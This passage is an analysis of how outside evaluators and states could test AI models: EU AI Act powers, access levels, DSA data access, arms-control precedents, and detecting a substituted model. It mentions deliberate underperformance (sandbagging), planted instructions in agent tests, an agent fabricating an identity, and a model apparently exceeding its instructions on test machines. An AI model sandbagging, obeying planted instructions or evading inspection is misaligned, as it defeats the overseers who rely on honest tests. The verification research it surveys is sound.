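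The gap may be partly due to a lack of staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone. A few lawyers can send a questionnaire, but testing an advanced model requires specialists whom the leading developers also want to hire.

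The law's reach is also in dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act's duties attach to models a company places on the EU market, but a model can do damage before anyone sells it. If the Act doesn't cover models before release, the AI Office would have clear authority only afterward, when AISI and CAISI have often finished their most useful work. The power to keep a model off the market by interim order suggests that the Commission reads the Act more broadly, but no court has ruled on this.

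### What the code promises outside evaluators

The code of practice is voluntary. A developer that signs it commits to one way of meeting the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign still has to obey the Act, including Articles 91 and 92.

The code's safety chapter, unofficially reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains two promises to outside evaluators. The first is that a signatory will have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before release, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators get "adequate" access, information and time. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, reasoning text and a version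 of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

The second promise applies after release. Signatories will give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to its least restricted counterpart. They won't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is close to the "safe harbour" that Longpre and colleagues had proposed, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted. The company writes the selection criteria and has to publish them.

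None of this gives any particular evaluator a right to access a model, and enforcement is indirect. Before releasing a model, a signatory must tell the AI Office what access its outside evaluators had, or explain why it used no outside evaluators. The AI Office can then ask questions, as it did in August.

### Three levels of access

The terms "adequate" and "appropriate" are vague, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a more precise reading. They treated access to the model, information about it and the time allowed as separate dimensions, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of the others. For example, an evaluator with access to gradients for three days may find less than one with a plain API for two months. Charnock and colleagues then combined the three dimensions into levels.

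| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and reasoning text, with and without safeguards | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, how the safeguards work | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choice | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 |

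Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum that the code requires, AL2 matches the best access that developers have provided, and AL3 goes beyond current practice. They think every leading developer could provide AL2. Some releases have not met even AL1, because SecureBio and AISI have each had fewer than 20 working days with a new model.

The levels may be too lenient about internals. The code lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators should get where appropriate, so an evaluator whose method needs them could argue that developers have already promised them under the code. Charnock and colleagues put activations and gradients in AL3 because they had found no case of outside evaluators getting them for a closed model, but what developers have done so far is weak evidence of what they have promised.

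### One test at each level

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help an amateur fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. The test has 200 multiple-choice questions, and virologists get 50% right. (All numbers in this example are invented.) With only an ordinary customer's access, the evaluator would see mostly refusals and learn little.

With AL1, the evaluator turns off the safeguards, and the model scores 40%. The mistakes in its reasoning text look genuine, and the developer says it removed virology papers from the training data. The evaluator would naturally conclude that the model knows less than an expert.

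With AL2, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on a few hundred other troubleshooting questions, and its score on the original 200 rises to 55%. The training may have brought out knowledge the model already had, or it may have taught the model some virology. To find out which, the evaluator can repeat the fine-tuning with questions about harmless laboratory work. If the score rises just as much, the model probably already had the knowledge.

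Log-probabilities also make the score more precise. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. If the evaluator samples one answer to each of $n$ questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from randomness in the model's answers. Reading the answer probabilities directly removes the second term. If the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, the standard error falls from 3.5 percentage points to 2.1. This works for multiple choice but not for a long written plan, and it is harder if the model reasons before it answers.

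With AL3, the evaluator can investigate why the model did badly at first. A probe trained on cases of deliberate underperformance might detect the same pattern of activations during the virology test. The detailed breakdown of the training data might show that some virology papers got past the developer's filter. Neither check is conclusive, but together they could explain the gap between 40% and 55%.

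Which score is more relevant to a release decision depends on who can fine-tune the model. If customers can't, 40% is closer to what they could get from it after a jailbreak. The 55% score matters more if the developer sells fine-tuning or if someone steals the weights.

The Commission can require a developer to give at least AL3 access to a model, while a private evaluator working under the code can only argue for that access.

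### The researchers' right to platform data

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers a stronger position. Article 40 lets "vetted" researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. The Christchurch Call researchers could get such data only from a company willing to share it.

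The researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, makes the decision. Applicants have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, and then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

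This solves the problem Shevlane's critics raised, because the company no longer chooses who may study it. Researchers can also ask for the results of experiments in which a platform showed different users different versions of a feature. Such experiments provide evidence about cause and effect, which the Christchurch pilot could not collect.

Vetted access began on 29 October 2025. Someone who applied on the first day might have waited until the spring of 2026 for any data, so the scheme has had little time to produce findings. The clearest early lessons come from another right in the same article, which gives researchers access to data that is already public without a coordinator having to vet them. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard to get. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

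The Commission had opened the case against X two years earlier. That is a long delay even for a study of a social network, and it is far too long for a test of an AI model. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months. Without interim measures, an AI developer that contested every step could probably delay an evaluation until the model was obsolete.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the vetted researchers in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, who choose their own questions and have to publish their results. The experts appointed under the AI Act work for the Commission and are bound to secrecy. A similar right for researchers to study AI models would be harder to design, because a model can be dangerous in ways that a table of recommendations is not. But it could start with access to the records of real use that OpenMined wanted auditors to study.

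### Can Brussels compel an American company?

Most of the leading developers' staff and many of their machines are in the United States. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model, but does not let it enter a data centre to get it. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it, collect the fine from its European business and restrict its sales, but none of these measures gives the Commission access to the model.

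American law could also forbid what European law requires. The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 would have done so if the Commission had already demanded access to Mythos. An American company would probably obey its own government. A demand for the weights would be the most likely to conflict with the export rules. The political climate is hostile too, and in December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

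A developer can also avoid having to give access by not offering its models in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld the multimodal versions of its Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unclear regulation.

The usual reply is that the EU, with about 450 million people, is too large a market to give up. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion makes a fifth of it in the EU, leaving would cost it €4 billion in sales every year, far more than the maximum fine of €600 million. This is a good argument that companies won't leave over a fine. It also means that a company with a very valuable secret might pay the fine and still refuse access to the model. The order to withdraw the model is therefore the stronger threat, because it puts the whole €4 billion at risk.

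That threat works best for products with many European customers. Anthropic supplies its Mythos models to a limited number of approved organisations, so it would lose little by excluding European ones. The EU therefore has the least leverage over some of the models that most need testing.

Companies are also warier of a regulator than of an adviser such as AISI. Anything they tell the AI Office could become evidence against them, so their lawyers have reason to keep the answers short. The AI Office prefers dialogue, apparently to get some of the openness that companies show AISI while holding its powers in reserve. The autumn's events suggest that it needs both dialogue and those powers, since the documents the companies volunteered were not enough.

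### The five questions under European law

| Question | AI Office | Outside evaluator under the code | Vetted researcher of platform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machine? | Normally the developer; the Commission, if it obtained the weights | Normally the developer | Depends on the coordinator's terms |
| What can the outsider see and do? | Up to everything an employee can | Whatever counts as adequate | Internal data, but no tests on the platform's algorithms |
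| What stops a leak? | Secrecy laws and security rules; an order to stop logging | Confidentiality terms; a promise not to store test questions | Vetting and security conditions |
| How does the outsider know it is genuine? | Fines for false information; possible inspection of the hosting computers | Mostly the developer's word | Mostly the platform's word, backed by fines |
| Who can end the access? | The Commission; in practice also a defiant developer or the US government | The developer, at some legal risk | The coordinator; in practice also a defiant platform |

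The AI Office could check model identity better than any other outside tester of closed models. With access to the hosting computers, its staff could compare a hash of the weights they tested with a hash of the weights that serve European customers. The Gemini evaluators had no way to do this. But the computers may be in America, and a developer could show inspectors one cluster and serve customers from another. To rule out such a substitution, the inspectors would have to choose the machines themselves and arrive with little warning, and the regulation describes no such visits.

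## Access between states that distrust each other: precedents and proposals

If a company shows the EU's AI Office the wrong model, the European Commission can fine it. A government that deceived another government this way would face no fine, because no court could make both of them obey. Governments have still found ways to examine things they keep secret from each other. Friendly governments have tested AI models together and set up joint research on medical records, and rivals have signed a treaty that opens their chemical plants to inspectors.

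### Joint tests among friendly institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs joint tests of AI models. China is not a member, according to UK AISI (2026). The second joint exercise compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, and every member except the United States took part.

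*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint testing exercise, in which Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of personal information, and AISI led the tests on hacking. The EU's AI Office helped run the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

For the Singapore-led part, the institutes took 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight languages, including Mandarin Chinese. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group tested for carelessness, for instance by having the agent post a list of messages that included a password. The agents' tools were simulated,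 so the agents could not hurt anyone.

The institutes tested two unnamed models. Model A, a large closed model, behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open one, in 23%. Across languages, the rates ranged from 33% to 57% for Model A and from 14% to 35% for Model B. Two other models also graded the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with the human graders in 15–41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient.

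These scores are rough. With 156 tasks and a single run, the standard error of a score near 46% is about 4 percentage points, so most differences between languages could be due to chance. Agents could also fail by mishandling their tools, which has little to do with safety. A few noticed that the environment was simulated. One of them made up an identity for a social security application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues said their main aim was to learn how to test agents.

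The exercise required little trust because nobody had to reveal a secret test or an unreleased model. Singapore ran the tests, and the other institutes checked the answers in the languages they knew. A rival could have joined on the same terms without revealing much. Smaller groups have also worked together, such as Singapore and South Korea on a test described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Members of the network still have their own interests. After hosting a meeting in San Diego, CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026).

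### Counting rare cancers across a border

A pilot with medical records came closer to the problem of secrets, because British and American researchers wanted to combine data that neither country could easily send abroad. Some childhood cancers affect fewer than two children per million each year, so one country has too few cases to study. GDS's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), a British government post from October 2025, describes how NHS England's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute worked around this:

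1. A researcher builds a query from a menu of approved types, such as counts, averages and survival tables.
2. The query runs inside both organisations' networks, and each produces only totals.
3. An enclave decrypts the two sets of totals and adds them, so neither side sees the other's figures.
4. The software adds random noise to each combined figure, with $\varepsilon = 1$, and hides any result below 5.

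The British registry completed its approvals in about two months, compared with more than a year for most international projects. The post appeared before the researchers had produced any real statistics, so it is evidence of faster approvals but not yet of useful results. The noise added to the counts could easily turn a true count of 8 into 6 or 10, which is a large error in research on very rare tumours. The post also gives no total privacy budget, so it doesn't show how well the noise protects a child who appears in many tables.

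The enclave's proof that it added the numbers correctly doesn't show that the numbers were true. That hardly mattered here, because neither registry had a reason to invent patients, but a state whose AI model is under examination may have a strong reason to supply a different model in its place.

### What changes between rivals

With no court to turn to, a state that catches a rival cheating has to punish it directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists options from abandoning the agreement to sanctions and military attack. All of them also hurt the state that uses them, so a rival may expect to get away with small violations.

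The host may also attack its own machines. Google would have put its cloud business at risk by breaking into its own enclave during the Gemini test, but a security service might consider such an attack part of its job. Academics have already broken enclave security with cheap equipment, and a state could also use specialist laboratories, spend months on the attack and put pressure on suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand attacks by states "substantial but … narrowing". One side would also have to trust chips designed in the other's country.

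Test questions become more sensitive too, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may reveal what the tester's own scientists know. A Carnegie Endowment article reposted by ozardiplo (2026) favours talks between the United States and China on how to organise such testing, but argues that neither side should share specialist knowledge in fields like biology or explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data.

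Finally, each side may treat the findings as intelligence. AISI tells the developer when it finds a way around an American model's safeguards, but an institute that found the same weakness in a rival's model might tell its own country's hackers. The suspicion is reasonable, because former American officials have defended AI safety talks with China partly as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

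Close allies can avoid much of this. Britain and the United States have jointly studied how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads, and a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified weapons information, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017). Rivals need methods that work without exchanging such information.

### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Chemical plants and military bases contain many legitimate secrets, so the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* combines a duty to let inspectors in with a right to hide things from them, known as managed access. A challenge inspection goes as follows:

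1. The accusing state names the site and explains its concern. The accused state, or host, learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
2. The inspectors come from the treaty's own organisation. No citizen of either state may be on the team.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival in the country, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
4. The host and the inspectors negotiate the exact boundary and what the inspectors may see inside it. The host has to let them in no later than 108 hours after they arrived.

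Inside the site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing for the presence of banned substances, so that a sample doesn't reveal a commercial recipe. It can also limit the number of buildings inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones.

In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it hid is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may protect national security, but may not use it as an excuse to conceal a violation. This rule would suit AI well. A developer that refused to show its model's architecture would have to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question, much as a platform that objects to a data request under the Digital Services Act has to propose an alternative.

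This timetable would work badly for AI. A chemical plant is hard to clear out in 108 hours, and its products can leave traces in soil and drains, which inspectors may sample, but a data centre can replace a model's weights in minutes or hours. The inspectors also have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site, and a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B would fit on a memory card.

Challenge inspections had little practical testing in the first two decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described such a request as "uncharted territory". States may hesitate to accuse one another formally, or fear being accused themselves. Inspectors of AI data centres would probably need routine visits that don't start with an accusation.

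### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

A country that has promised to dismantle a nuclear warhead may invite foreign inspectors to watch. The inspectors want to know that the object is a real warhead, but the host must not let them learn how to build one. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported on three years of work on this problem, including an exercise in Norway in June 2009.

Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed "Torland", and British experts played inspectors from the non-nuclear "Luvania". Torland dismantled a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so no real secret was at risk.

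The central device was an information barrier. A detector measured the gamma radiation coming from a sealed container, and a small computer compared the measurements with those expected from the declared material. It then showed a green light if enough of the material was present and a red light if not, and immediately deleted all other data. Because the light was all that anyone saw, the two countries designed the device together from ordinary electronic parts. The inspectors could ask the host to replace a part and take the original away to examine.

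The inspectors tracked the bomb from room to room with cameras, radiation monitors and seals. They marked each seal with glitter in glue, which forms a random pattern that is very hard to copy, and compared photographs to check that nobody had swapped it. The host supplied the clothing, pens and numbered notepads, read the inspectors' notes before releasing them, and kept guards nearby. But seals peeled off painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could take measurements without supervision.

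The green light came on all four times, and the inspectors had high confidence that the same object had gone through the whole process. But they could not confirm that it had originally been a bomb, because the host could have put some of the right material in a bomb casing. The participants called this the "initialisation problem" and left it unsolved. They also acted out some of the hardest steps instead of doing them, such as checking that equipment from the host was genuine. Norway and Britain are allies, and neither gained anything by cheating, so the exercise tested the procedures but revealed much less about how they would work between states that distrust each other.

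### From warheads to weights

Several of these ideas have counterparts in software, but none carries over perfectly.

| In the warhead exercise | For an AI model | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A red or green light | An enclave that reports only "pass" or "fail" | Physicists agree on how to detect plutonium, but experts don't agree on which tests show that a model is safe |
| Both sides design a simple detector | Both sides design the test server | A modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors |
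| Inspectors take parts away to check | Inspectors choose some servers to use and others to take apart | Taking a chip apart may not reveal a well-hidden change |
| Seals and cameras follow the warhead | A hash identifies the weights | The host can copy the weights and alter the copy |

The most important difference between inspecting missiles and inspecting AI models may be that nobody has a comparable physical measurement for a dangerous model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. An inspection of an AI model could show only that it had passed a test the two sides had agreed on, and a host that knew the test could prepare for it.

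Letting inspectors choose the hardware at random works better. If the host supplies ten identical servers, the inspectors can pick one for the test and take the other nine apart. If the host had tampered with one server, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of taking it apart and a 10% chance of using it for the test. The GPUs in ten eight-GPU servers would cost about $2.4 million, based on the price of about $30,000 that Baker and colleagues cite for an Nvidia H100. That is cheap for a state, but the method works only if the inspectors would find the tampering when they examined the server.

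Pass-or-fail results can also leak secrets, even though a thousand of them take up only 125 bytes, far too little to steal a model. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among about a million, so a series of tests could show which classified facts a model had learned. Norway and the United Kingdom warned of a similar problem in inspections, where individually harmless answers can become sensitive when combined. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the types and number of questions, as well as the size of the answers.

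### How a host could offer the wrong model

For AI, the initialisation problem is one of model identity. A host could present an older or smaller model than the one it uses, or a version trained to refuse dangerous requests or do badly on dangerous topics, while keeping the original. It could also present the genuine weights but use them elsewhere with better tools and fewer filters. In each case, the inspectors might run a sound test and learn little about the system that concerned them.

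Matching hashes are the most exact remedy, provided that enclaves report them both during the test and when the model is in use. Between rivals, before seeing any questions, the host would also have to register a hash of every large model it uses. *KNOX* (2026) goes further with a design in which an enclave signs a record tying each output to its input and to the hash of the weights that produced it. Developers could not simply enable this for today's cloud customers, because *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell enclaves but don't offer this protection through their main services for running AI models.

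A state could try to extract a chip's signing key and forge the reports. It could also leave the registered weights alone and change the result through the surrounding code, for example with a small add-on file, so the hash has to cover the code as well. Ordinary updates are a separate problem because they also change the hash. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest a secure log of every change, which could show that the model in use differs only slightly from the one tested. But even a slight difference can be harmful, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training.

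The inspectors could also compare the tested model with the public service. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this using only the text that a service returns. Suppose the claimed model would have given token $t$ of an answer the probability $p_t$. The token's surprisal is $s_t = -\log p_t$, which is high for unlikely tokens. If $H_t$ is the surprisal to expect at that point and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, the score for the answer is

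$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Answers from the claimed model should mostly score near zero. An honest provider may use a different temperature or other settings, which shift all the scores together. The method therefore first finds the temperature that best centres the scores, then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

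The researchers tried this on 26 honest services and simulated dishonest ones by mixing in answers from other models. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers coming from a substitute, the method detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any honest service. It did much worse when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. It then almost never detected a change in a tenth of the answers, and detected a change in a quarter of them only 7% of the time. A state that wanted to deceive inspectors would probably choose a similarly close substitute.

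The method also needs the claimed model's weights to calculate the scores, as does a rival method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). For a closed model, the inspectors could collect answers from the public service and have the enclave that holds the tested weights score them. Comparing benchmark results would not require the weights, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that compressed models scored almost the same as the originals. Whichever method the inspectors use, the host could serve the tested model to the public and keep another for its army or its own researchers.

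Visits to data centres could catch some of this. If a fraction $f$ of a site's servers run an unregistered model and inspectors check $m$ servers at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

If a fraction $f$ of the servers run unregistered weights, 45 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them when $f$ is 5%, but only a 20% chance when $f$ is 0.5%. The host could also load the registered weights on every server before the inspectors arrived, which would make $f$ zero for the day. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as an established but invasive way to check where chips are. Finding out which model the chips run requires even more access.

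Continuous recording might help inspectors catch a host that removes evidence before they visit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records evidence of everything entering and leaving a group of AI computers. Inspectors could later run some of the recorded requests through the registered model on computers they trusted and check whether the outputs matched. Small differences in hardware and software can change a model's output, so the inspectors would need to control those differences or allow for them. The host might also run its real model at an undeclared site, which comparing known models would not reveal, so most proposals for AI agreements also involve tracking chips.

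### Proposals for testing under an agreement

Baker and colleagues give the fullest description of a place where two rival states could test a model. Their "trusted cluster" is a small group of computers with two layers of protection. The inspecting state supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The host controls the space around them, including the communication lines, and watches what people carry out. It may need to line the room with metal to block radio signals. The cluster takes in the host's weights and outputs a very small result.

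This avoids the main weakness of the Gemini test, in which the evaluators had to trust the computers of the company they were testing. But the host would have to load its weights, its most valuable file, onto a rival's computers and rely on the room to contain them. If the room were on the host's territory, the inspectors' secrets would also be at risk, because soldiers could seize the computers. Putting the room in a neutral country would reduce this risk, but the host would then have to send its weights abroad.

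A trusted cluster can test only what the host brings to it. Baker and colleagues therefore describe six layers of checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors for things like power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The last three need little new technology. They rely on people who know what happened, as METR's interviews at Anthropic did. But an employee who reveals a state secret risks much more than losing a job.

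Estimates of when the technical parts could be ready vary little. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that states could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort. It proposes special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a way to prove the same model was used in training, testing and deployment was one to four years away, but they were unsure whether existing chips could ever be secure enough against a state.

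Scher and Thiergart also suggest an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both countries build and trust. It would experiment on a model, fine-tune it if necessary and report only a conclusion. This could allow much deeper tests than a fixed list of questions, but both countries would have to be sure that the bot was competent and that neither had secretly influenced it. Mythos 5's behaviour on AISI's test machines gives them reason to doubt that the bot would stay within its instructions. Until such tools exist, inspectors with access to the host's code could watch the host run its own tests, although they might learn a great deal about the model.

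Some proposals focus on who should do the testing. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* proposes a neutral standards body to set rules on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors to check models before release. It would be hard to find auditors whom both countries accept. The chemical weapons treaty deals with this problem by excluding citizens of both sides, but doing the same here would rule out many of the people who know how to test advanced models.

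*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes relying less on tests. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track the chips, which can be counted and which a host can't copy as it can a file. But a limit on computing is only a rough substitute for knowing what a model can do, and by the proposal's own account, better training methods would make the limit less effective.

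The technical proposals leave two large gaps. First, tests may miss what a model can do, especially if the host or the model itself makes it underperform. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems. The second gap is political. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges that it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and that legal and commercial obstacles might stop an agreement before technical ones did. Baker and colleagues say inspection powers could be abused to steal information or concentrate power.

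### American and Chinese access, and the talks so far

No Chinese developer appears to have publicly agreed to let a foreign government test an unreleased model, and no American developer appears to have offered this to a Chinese institute. Chinese testers can download American open models such as gpt-oss, as CAISI does with Chinese ones, but not the strongest closed models. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University describes a resulting stand-off in which Beijing sees tests built around closed American models as serving the companies that own them, while Washington finds open safety pledges unconvincing without outside checks. Dong argues that the two countries should start verifying before they trust each other, as the Cold War powers did.

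Access for other countries tends to follow alliances. In June 2026 South Korea became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, according to Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country to Forge AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026). South Korea's AI safety institute and OpenAI will exchange technical information and work on how to evaluate AI security. The announcement includes no commitment to early access to models.

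At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold AI safety talks. Before the talks in September, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides then proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Chinese state media outlet Xinhua described the wider trade consultations as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

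Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later but signed no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they did agree to a communication channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November. The outcome of that round does not seem to be public. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump was meanwhile rejecting AI guardrails in public. Unofficial talks have been steadier, with twelve rounds between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua since 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

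None of these reports mentions governments testing each other's models. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended using the official dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. That would require each government to decide who speaks for it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several American agencies are competing for control of model evaluation, and that China has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of its most advanced models. An incident channel is easier to set up because each country decides what to report, but a country that received a warning about a dangerous model would still have no way to examine it.
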